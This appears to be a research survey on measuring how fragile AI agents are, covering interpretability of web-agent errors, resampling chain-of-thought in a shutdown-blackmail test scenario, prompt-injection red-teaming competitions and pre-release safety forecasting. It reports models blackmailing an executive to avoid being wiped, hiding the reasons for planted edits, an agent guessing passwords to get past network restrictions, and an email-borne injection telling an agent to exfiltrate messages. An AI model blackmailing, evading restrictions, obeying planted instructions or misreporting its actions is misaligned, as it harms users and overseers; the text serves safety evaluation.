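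Even the loss in a single row measures only a change in the model's prediction. The new token might be a harmless synonym or turn a safe command into one that deletes a database. To measure how fragile an agent's situation is, a researcher has to let the agent act on the new prediction and see how the task turns out.

### Comparing two runs of a web agent

Comparing activations becomes very difficult once an agent starts to act. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, as it carried out tasks on live websites in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* At each step the agent received a list of the available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For instance, it might try to type in a search box that didn't exist.

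A standard way to find the cause of such an error is to take two runs that differ in one respect, copy activations from one into the other, and see which copies change the result. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step. An agent's action changes both what it observes next and the history in its prompt, so a difference in later activations could come from any of these changes.

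This problem does not affect true criticality or replay methods in the same way, because they compare the final results of two runs and don't require the activations to match. However, the tester must be able to restore the state, which is rarely possible with a live website.

The effect of the same perturbation also depended on the agent's history. In one experiment, Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the model's representation of the action list at steps where the agent had originally chosen a valid action. The noise changed the choice when the list was the agent's only source for that action. In about half of the cases, the agent had used the same page element earlier and could recover it from its history. A tester who ignored the history would average these two kinds of state.

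Forcing a part to malfunction also produced errors unlike those the agent makes on its own. Adding noise to attention heads or amplifying a feed-forward block tenfold sometimes made the agent name an element that didn't exist, but the name could be a meaningless string of letters and zeros. Its natural errors were plausible phrases, such as an instruction to search for a car's make or model. This matters for fragility because software may run a plausible wrong command but will usually reject a meaningless one.

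### Optimised and random changes

An adversarial test changes a model's activations at one layer, searching for the most harmful change up to a maximum length. A random test adds changes of the same length in random directions. If the search succeeds, the optimised change is at least as harmful as any of the random ones. The gap should usually be large, since a random change spreads over thousands of directions and few of them affect any particular behaviour. This is good reason to expect optimised changes to reveal unsafe behaviour that random changes of the same length miss. The studies discussed here provide only indirect evidence for this, because none of them reports comparing optimised and random changes on a safety test.

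The clearest comparison between targeted and random changes uses ordinary text. When Oskin removed the 128 components that contributed most to a prediction, nearly every prediction changed. Removing up to 128 random components changed at most 5% of predictions. A random test can therefore miss a lot, but the two sets of components matched only in number. The top contributors probably had much larger outputs, so removing them was a larger change as well as a better-targeted one.

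Random changes can still reveal general properties of a network. Morcos and colleagues found that image classifiers that had memorised random labels were more sensitive to noise and to the removal of random units than classifiers trained on correct labels. Across 192 classifiers with different training settings, robustness to random removal correlated at 0.91 with accuracy on new images. These results describe whole networks and don't show which inputs are dangerous.

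Aghzal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise from the model's activations when the web agent was about to invent an action. Shifting the activations along the direction the classifier had learned corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. The best adjustment of whole heads and blocks corrected only 8.9% and spoiled 2.4%. However, the learned direction lost much of its effect when the researchers slightly changed the format of the action list, so a test built on such a direction could miss the same weakness after a small change to the prompt.

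The closest evidence on unsafe behaviour comes from Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, who tried to make GPT-2 Small less toxic. They searched for a few connections to cut, out of 11,611, that would make the model worse at predicting toxic posts from an online forum but not worse at ordinary text. These are the average toxicity scores of its replies to toxic prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

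| Version of the model | All toxic prompts | Prompts with the most toxic original replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 |
| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 0.567 |
| 84 connections set to their means | 0.280 | 0.441 |

With either zeros or means as the replacement, a small cut reduced toxicity without making the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. We can't judge which replacement works better from the numbers of connections cut, because the two searches also weighted toxic text differently.

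The main comparison in *Circuit Breaking* was with several kinds of retraining, not with cutting 12 random connections, so that comparison doesn't show how much the search contributed. The search looked for cuts that make the model safer, whereas a tester measuring fragility would look for the smallest cut that makes a harmless model toxic.

These experiments are weak evidence about the safety of current agents. The models have at most seven billion parameters, and the errors are mostly wrong words or buttons that don't exist. None of the studies shows a case where choosing between random and optimised changes to the activations affected a decision about whether a system was safe to use.

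Optimised changes to activations can also overstate danger, because there may be no input that produces them. Someone who can only send text to a model can't set its activations directly, although someone with a copy of the weights can. Showing that no small change is harmful would still be useful. If no change of length ε or less to the full set of activations at one layer can cause a harmful next token, then neither can any altered prompt that has the same number of tokens and moves those activations by ε or less, because the prompt affects later layers only through those activations. But failing to find a harmful change doesn't prove that none exists.

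## Changing one step in a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. It writes each sentence based on the text so far, so a tester can change one sentence, let the model continue, and see whether its decision changes. This is easier than comparing activations across an agent's steps because, until the model acts, the text so far is its entire state, and a tester can restore that state by feeding the same text back in.

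The result can depend heavily on where the new sentence comes from. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models whose reasoning was leading towards blackmail. Inserting sentences that the researchers had written or taken from elsewhere hardly changed how often the models blackmailed someone. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at the same point reduced blackmail by up to 100%.

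### Seven minutes before shutdown

In the test scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. The session starts at 4:53 pm. The emails show that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 pm and install a replacement, and that only the new chief technology officer can stop this. They also show that he is having an affair and is desperate to keep it secret. The model's task is to go through the emails and answer those that need a reply, but its instructions also tell it to consider what the situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

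Macar and colleagues adapted the scenario from tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which several models tried to blackmail an executive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) presents those results as self-protective behaviour that follows from having a goal. It adds that Anthropic designed the scenarios to create difficult choices and had not seen this behaviour in real use.

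Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open models in the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. At each sentence, they had the same model write 100 new continuations. GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the final responses into six categories, ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

### How much one sentence matters

To measure a sentence's importance, a tester can compare the outcomes with and without it. Several of the same researchers had worked out how to do this on maths problems in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). They used *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

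D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over all outcomes a, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose a model blackmails 90% of the time if a sentence stays (Q) and 50% of the time if a different one replaces it (P). The divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

*Thought Anchors* compares two importance measures:

- *Forced-answer importance* stops the model just before the sentence and makes it answer immediately, 100 times. It does the same just after the sentence and takes the divergence between the two sets of answers.
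- *Counterfactual importance* lets the model finish its reasoning. It compares the final answers when the sentence stays with those when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. A second network judges how similar two sentences are, and "different" means less similar than the median pair.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the two measures on a 14-billion-parameter model, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard problems. Calculations had the most forced-answer importance, while plans and expressions of doubt had the most counterfactual importance. Calculations have little counterfactual importance because the model will usually do them anyway once it has chosen a plan.

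In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer of 19. The share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the change, because it had not yet done the conversion.

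Counterfactual importance and true criticality both let the task play out after the change. But counterfactual importance doesn't measure loss, because KL divergence is positive whether a change makes blackmail more or less likely. It can also be as large for a shift from explicit blackmail to a veiled threat as for a shift to accepting the shutdown. A measure of fragility would have to assign a loss to each outcome. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a solution of average length has 144 sentences and so needs about 14,400 continuations.

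### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence may achieve little if the model makes the same point again two sentences later. The rest of a network can similarly compensate for an ablated part. Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's *resilience*, the number of times they have to resample before it stays away:

1. Have the model write a new continuation from the sentence onwards.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
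3. If it is closer than a set threshold, add one to the count and resample again from there.
4. Stop when no sentence is close enough.

They then recalculated counterfactual importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Before this correction, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. Afterwards, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out, such as a proposal to email the officer and threaten to expose his affair.

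Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their corrected importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.003 means the probability of blackmail changed by less than four percentage points. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect.

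The self-preservation category was also broad enough, since the labelling instructions included any plan that emphasised survival. If anything, this should have raised the category's importance.

### Sentences that the model could have written

An edit is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if not. To get an on-policy edit, Macar and colleagues had the model write a batch of possible next sentences and kept those with the meaning they wanted. They looked for six kinds of sentence that might discourage blackmail, including doubts, ethical concerns and alternative plans.

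They compared these with three kinds of off-policy edit: sentences written by hand, by other models, and by the same model in another run. Even a sentence from the same model may not fit its new context, which is also a weakness of resample ablation.

The off-policy edits changed the rates of blackmail very little, and also had little effect in a related scenario about whistleblowing. The on-policy edits had much larger effects, and eliminated the behaviour completely for some targets. The pattern was similar whether the researchers edited the most important positions or random ones.

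However, the off-policy edits did influence the next few words. Macar and colleagues also classified the immediate reaction to each insertion, here for blackmail and for a set of maths problems:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no reaction | Blackmail: plan changes | Maths: no reaction | Maths: plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
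| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Same model, at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, a hand-written (off-policy) sentence changed the immediate plan almost as often as one the model had generated itself (on-policy). But it changed the final decision much less often, so the models probably tended to return to blackmail after an off-policy edit. Checking only the next sentence would have missed this. In maths, the models reacted most often to hand-written sentences, so the advantage of on-policy edits may not extend to every kind of task.

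One likely reason for the difference is that the model's own sentences address what it has just written. In one run, the model speculated that the officer's lover might have his passcode. Its own alternative sentence, "However, that's speculative", led it to consider writing to the board about the risks of the shutdown instead. A hand-written doubt, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", would fit almost anywhere in the reasoning, and in one example the model ignored it. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These still worked less well than resampling, so making each word likely isn't enough.

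On-policy edits come close to the realistic-error model, but they don't account for how often the model would write each sentence on its own. Suppose a certain doubt always prevents blackmail, but the model writes it at that point in only 2% of runs. Inserting it would have an effect of 100%, but the doubt would prevent blackmail in only 2% of ordinary runs. To measure fragility under realistic errors, a tester would also have to count how often each kind of sentence appears before any filtering.

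### What this changes about the blackmail result

The on-policy edits show that in many cases the models had not yet settled on blackmail. A tester who used only the artificial edits would conclude that they had, and that doubt would make no difference. The on-policy results also suggest that training a model to raise its own specific doubts could help prevent blackmail, even though pasting in generic doubts does not.

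The results also weaken the case that self-preservation drives the blackmail. Deleting every statement about survival from a model's reasoning should reduce blackmail only slightly. Watching for plans that use someone's secret as leverage looks more promising.

But the threat of shutdown may still affect what the model does. Deleting a sentence about survival from the model's reasoning leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, and the model can respond to them without stating a motive. The experiment therefore tests the effect of stating the motive, and one would have to remove the planned shutdown from the emails to test the effect of the threat. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and note that a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

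The evidence is also limited to four open models from 2025 or earlier, and most of it comes from one elaborate scenario. GPT-4.1-mini labelled both the sentences and the outcomes, so its mistakes could affect both sides of the comparison. Most importantly for security, the model's own alternatives don't represent text planted by an attacker, who can choose words that the model would never have written.

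### When outside text does change the answer

Off-policy text can greatly change a model's answer if it gives a direct order. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared more than 99% of the time. They then added a sentence to the models' reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out, and did the same with the expected answers to 49 other questions. Over 30,000 edited runs, the expected answer appeared 56 to 93 percentage points less often, depending on the model and the reason.

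Some of the planted reasons were absurd, such as hating humans. When Hao and colleagues asked the models about the omission, they gave the absurd reason in only 1% to 18% of cases and usually offered an unrelated explanation. A supervisor who relied on the model's explanation would rarely discover the cause.

This result is consistent with the blackmail study. "I should avoid Einstein" specifies exactly what the model should do, whereas "But I'm not sure" leaves it free to continue with its plan. Leaving a name off a list also has no consequences within the task. The near-zero effects in the blackmail study therefore show only that some mild outside sentences failed, and testing a handful of mild sentences is a poor way to find the most effective edit.

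The models in the blackmail study ignored outside text, but probably not because they recognised it as foreign. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have edited their reasoning. The models detected edits only slightly more often than chance, and without the warning they did no better than guessing. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. This evidence is indirect because the study used different models working on exam questions, and because a model could react to an odd sentence without being able to report it.

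von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, compared harmless, random and hostile edits directly. They took maths, science and logic problems that nine open models had all solved, then made seven kinds of edit at five points in each solution. The harmless edits included a rewording of all the reasoning so far, the random ones included unrelated text from Wikipedia, and the hostile ones included a false mathematical fact. In all, the models wrote 2.9 million continuations.

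The models usually recovered from all three kinds of change. On the maths problems, the rewording lowered accuracy most consistently, although it kept the meaning and the researchers had classed it as harmless. It removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with only 7% to 8% in the reworded versions, both before and after the edit. The models carried on in the more confident style and corrected themselves less. Similarly, a change in brightness could harm Atari agents as much as an optimised attack.

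However, the hostile edits were a weak test of the worst case, because another model wrote most of them in a single attempt and nobody searched for the most damaging edit. Adding a random Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the average length of the reasoning, even when the final answer was correct.

### Finding the step that decided a run

Like *ReplayRCA*, several other methods from 2026 change one step of an agent's run and then let the agent continue. The run can include searches, code and other actions.

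*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run. A step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across school maths, programming, web questions and medical research. The rate was highest for school maths (52.4%) and lowest for web questions (21.9%), where the agent had often failed to find the information.

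These figures probably overstate how often a single step caused the failure. Where the researchers could not rerun the task automatically, another model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. A manual check confirmed 91% of a sample of repairs on web questions and 86% on medical research. The model that proposed corrections also had access to the right answer but was told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on web questions and 6 on medical research, so some corrections may have worked because they revealed the answer.

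*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses decisive steps as training data. A stronger model suggests five alternative actions at each step of a failed run, and a judge model selects steps where the agent's action looks poor and an alternative looks good. The original agent then continues from the alternative. The researchers keep the example only if the agent succeeds, which ensures the improvement is within its abilities. Training on these examples raised an eight-billion-parameter agent's score on a set of research questions from 35.9% to 49.5%.

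Without the reruns, there were 4,126 training examples instead of 671, but the score reached only 43.6%. Only about one in six of the changes that the judge considered promising rescued the run. The paper reports that the method needs supervision at just 16% of steps. That figure is the ratio of 671 to 4,126, so it seems to be a share of the promising changes and shouldn't be used to estimate how many steps are critical.

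Both methods treat a single success as proof that a step was decisive, but that success could be luck. Suppose an agent would succeed 10% of the time if it tried again from any step. Three tries at each of ten steps would then produce at least one success 96% of the time, even if none of the corrections helped. This is why *ReplayRCA* also replays the original action.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested every step except the last in 1,864 runs, including successful ones. At each step they gave the agent one of four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect on its goal, a critique, an action from a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

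The best step for helping the agent usually differed from the step where it went wrong. Help worked best in the middle of a recoverable run, but a judge typically placed the first error in the last third. The best place to intervene also depended on which of the four kinds of help was given, and the correlations between their rankings of the steps in a run were only 0.02 to 0.19. Calling a step "decisive" therefore means little without specifying what change to make there.

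Some outcomes may not have a single decisive step. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, then moved the first part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and this rate usually rose gradually. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so a search for one decisive sentence would have missed its effect.

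### Turning a failure into a success, or a success into harm

Methods for repairing failed runs look for steps where a better action would have saved the task. These can be completely different from the fragile steps, where a worse action would do harm. Suppose an agent has to find an old report and then delete a disposable test copy of a database. It searches the wrong folder and never finds the report, but it deletes the right copy. A repair method would flag the search but not the deletion, because the agent made the right choice there. Yet the deletion was far more dangerous if the main database had nearly the same name, as in state C of the invented example.

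It is also harder to rescue a task by changing one step than to ruin it. After a correction, the agent still has to get the remaining steps right. If ten steps remain and it has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds only about 60% of the time. But deleting the main database does immediate damage, whatever the agent does next. A step can therefore seem unimportant when we look only for corrections that rescue the task, even though one mistake there would be ruinous.

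The benchmarks behind these methods mostly record whether the agent succeeded, which is a poor measure of the damage it could have done. A wrong answer to a quiz question hurts nobody, and an agent can leak a password while completing its task.

The blackmail study has a similar limitation, because its chains of thought all ended in blackmail. It shows that a small change could often prevent the harm, but it didn't test whether an equally small change could push a harmless run into blackmail, which matters more for safety.

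Some studies do test whether an intervention can turn success into failure. Von Recum and colleagues began with problems that the models had solved. Li, Duan and colleagues found that giving help at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even interventions meant to help therefore carry a risk. Part of the drop may be due to chance, since a repeat of a perfect run can score lower but not higher.

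Recent work on safety monitors looks at harm directly. *StepSafe* (2026) labels two moments in an unsafe run, the first unsafe action and the first action that does irreversible or other actual harm. Any gap between them gives a supervisor time to step in. *StepGuard* (2026) keeps an unsafe run up to the risky step and generates continuations from there in which the agent refuses or finds a safer way to help. Both start from runs that contain a danger, so they can't identify harmless runs that came close to disaster.

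A direct test would take harmless runs, resample the agent's action at every step, and count how many continuations end in harm. But by the 3/n rule, ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 1,000 at a single step takes about 3,000 harmless continuations. A single run of 20 steps would need about 60,000, almost three-quarters of the number that Li, Duan and colleagues used for all 1,864 of their runs.

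## Red-teaming of tool-using agents

Finding rare harms by resampling an agent's actions at every step takes a lot of computation, so developers also invite people to look for them. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. For agents that use tools, the main worry is *prompt injection*, where someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (safety report) for the model Claude Opus 5 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an email. Hidden text in the email tells the agent to send the company's recent internal messages to an outsider, and the agent may obey as if the user had asked.

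Prompt injection perturbs a tool's response, and red-teaming is a search for the most harmful perturbation. Attack success rates depend heavily on how hard the red-teamers searched, how many tries they had and what they were allowed to know.

### Two public competitions

The security company Gray Swan has run the largest of these searches as public competitions with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models. The agents had explicit rules to follow and worked in 44 simulated settings, in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. About 1.8 million attempts produced over 62,000 violations, or about one per 29 attempts. Every model broke its rules in every setting. In a talk about the competition, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) gave the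 rate as one violation per 25 chats, although the totals in the talk come to about one in 33.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a later competition, limited to prompt injection, with 464 participants and 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no hint of it. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times in 271,588 chats, or about 3.2% of the time. The rate per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

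The success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten a weak model rarely worked on more robust ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. One participant found a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single discovery can therefore threaten many products, just as the ring attack on KataGo also beat other Go programs.

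Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much. But failed attempts by people still searching for a working attack lower the rates. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had beaten, at least half worked again. Someone who copies a proven attack in a similar setting could therefore succeed far more than 0.5% of the time.

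### One attempt or a hundred

One violation per 25 chats is a success rate of 4% per attempt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack attempt independently has a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 34% after ten attempts and 98% after a hundred. The 4% figure is relevant if an attacker gets a single try before a filter blocks them, and the 98% figure if they can keep trying unnoticed.

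Attempts are rarely independent, though, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The figures almost exactly fit a simple mixture in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the tasks and no chance on the rest, which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures could fit too, but any variation between tasks makes repeated attempts succeed less often than independent ones would, since further attempts on an easy task add little.

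Attackers can succeed at the same rate per attempt against two agents that have very different weaknesses. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios, while all 15 or so computer successes came from one of 14, where the rate was about 7.5%. The developer has at least 13 fragile situations to fix in coding and one in computer use.

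### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun and useful for comparing models, but it goes out of date. Gray Swan turned the 2025 competition into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, and at the time most agents broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark because several generations of Claude models had scored at or near the maximum. Those models could still be beaten by attackers who revised their attacks.

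Anthropic's system card makes it possible to compare four models under different kinds of attack, all without extra safeguards and with the models allowed to reason before acting:

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 tries | Shade, coding: success per attempt | Professional red-teamers, web browser: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% |
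| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.70% |

The fixed attacks came from a newer Gray Swan competition. Sonnet 5 was the least robust of the four models against them, but the most robust in both other tests. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the fixed attacks, yet browser attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Relying on the fixed set to choose a model for a browsing agent would therefore be a bad mistake.

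The three tests also used different tasks, so not all of this is due to the type of attack. Shade had also learned its attacks on earlier models than the ones Anthropic tested, so an attacker trained directly on the newer models might have found more.

*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with a more uniform set of targets, but it used 7,826 harmful requests made directly to models rather than to agents with tools. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, but a search that kept revising its attempts got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests.

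### Searches that find the same weakness again

Even an attacker with a high success rate may be exploring very little. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated red-teamers, which are language models that learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Developers use these attacks for adversarial training. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, the red-teamer PISmith succeeded 68.75% of the time and another, RL-Hammer, 33.39%. Going by success rate alone, PISmith's attacks should be the better training material.

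An agent trained on PISmith's attacks resisted new attacks less well than an agent trained on another set. Of three attacks that neither agent had seen, the strongest succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% of the time against the other. The likely reason is that PISmith had found one strategy that worked and kept rewording it, so training on thousands of its attacks fixed little more than one weakness. Rewarding varied wording doesn't solve this, because a red-teamer can change its phrasing and keep its strategy.

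He and colleagues instead reward a red-teamer for successful attacks that its earlier strategies can't account for. Fixed attacks almost never succeeded against agents trained on those attacks. But on one benchmark, searches that adapted to the agent during the test succeeded up to 10% of the time, depending on the model. A tester who used only the fixed attacks would have judged all of these agents practically safe.

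Human imagination can limit a search in a similar way. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft had language models bargain over coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds, it never sold at a loss. The researchers then used 2,500 Wikipedia articles on many subjects to generate about 30,000 strange bargaining strategies, such as citing an invented treaty that caps the price of coffee. GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of rounds against these strategies, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did so in 17.1%.

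The researchers report that the models resisted familiar tactics such as appeals to authority, but they give no rate for them. The effect on GPT-5 may be smaller than it looks, because by the 3/n rule, no losses in 1,000 ordinary rounds is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 0.3%. They report no ordinary rounds for Qwen3-4B, so some of its losses may just come from bad bargaining. The experiment is good evidence that strange arguments can work, but weaker evidence about how much more dangerous they are than ordinary ones.

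### Attacks that nobody can deliver

A high attack rate can also overstate danger, because it assumes that the attack reaches the agent. The rate of harm in use is roughly

P(the agent reads planted instructions) × P(it obeys them, given that it reads them)

and red-teaming measures only the second factor. Suppose that one agent obeys 8% of planted instructions but reads only a company's internal files, where one document in 100,000 contains any. Another obeys just 0.5% but reads public web pages, where one in 1,000 does. The first agent is compromised 0.8 times per million documents and the second 5 times. The agent that looks sixteen times as vulnerable in a red-teaming test is actually the safer of the two.

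Anthropic chose the scenarios in its browser test so that the model would always see the attack, which sets the first factor to 1. The company calls the assumptions behind its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Testing a model without its safeguards can also overstate the risk to users. Anthropic ran the browser test inside its product Claude Cowork, which always has at least some protection. With the strongest protection on, none of 1,290 attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, down from a success rate of 29.7%. The 29.7% figure is useful to the people training the model, but it is a poor estimate of the risk to the product's users.

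According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further competition rounds in 2026 and has set up a three-week contest against agents with the same surrounding software that customers use. These more realistic conditions should remove some of the overstatement, though they still can't measure how often real attackers will try.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught some attempts by the model to get around network restrictions. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after an accidental logout. Red-teaming is a poor way to estimate how often this happens, because red-teamers choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble.

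*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave. In the first, OpenAI took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The forecast was the share of replies that automated graders marked as misbehavior. After the model's release, OpenAI used the same graders to measure the real rate. The other method, which OpenAI normally relies on for its safety reports, used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

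When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. The comparison covers at most 27 cases (nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases), but the gap is large. Prompts chosen for being difficult seem to give little indication of which problems will become more common in ordinary use.

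The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive, and for GPT-5.4 they did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

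Tools make the environment particularly hard to copy. An agent may depend on hundreds of tool calls, and repeating them on live systems could cause damage. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test on 120,000 runs of coding agents used by OpenAI employees. Another language model simulated the tools, with access to the original code and a database of past tool responses. The simulated runs passed for real ones 49.5% of the time, where 50% would be a perfect imitation. Without access to the code and past responses, they passed only 11.6% of the time.

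Replaying conversations can't replace red-teaming, because it misses anything rare. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A behavior rarer than that could still occur up to 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages a day.

### Forecasting the worst query

Testers can sometimes estimate the risk from rare queries without seeing a single failure. A model's replies are partly random, so a query that has always produced a safe reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, p. A tester can estimate p by sampling many replies or, for a specific harmful sentence, calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities.

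Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches:

P(p ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

This is roughly the worst query to expect among n. To forecast it for a large n, the researchers give each query a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, statistical theory predicts that the share of queries scoring above ψ falls off exponentially once ψ is high enough. With S(ψ) for that share,

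log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method then has three steps:

1. Score the queries in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, which gives a and b.
3. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert this back to a probability.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks in size by a third each time. The forecast is then 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly have found nothing.

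Harm can also become likely even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and forecast it by drawing probabilities from the test set and the fitted line.

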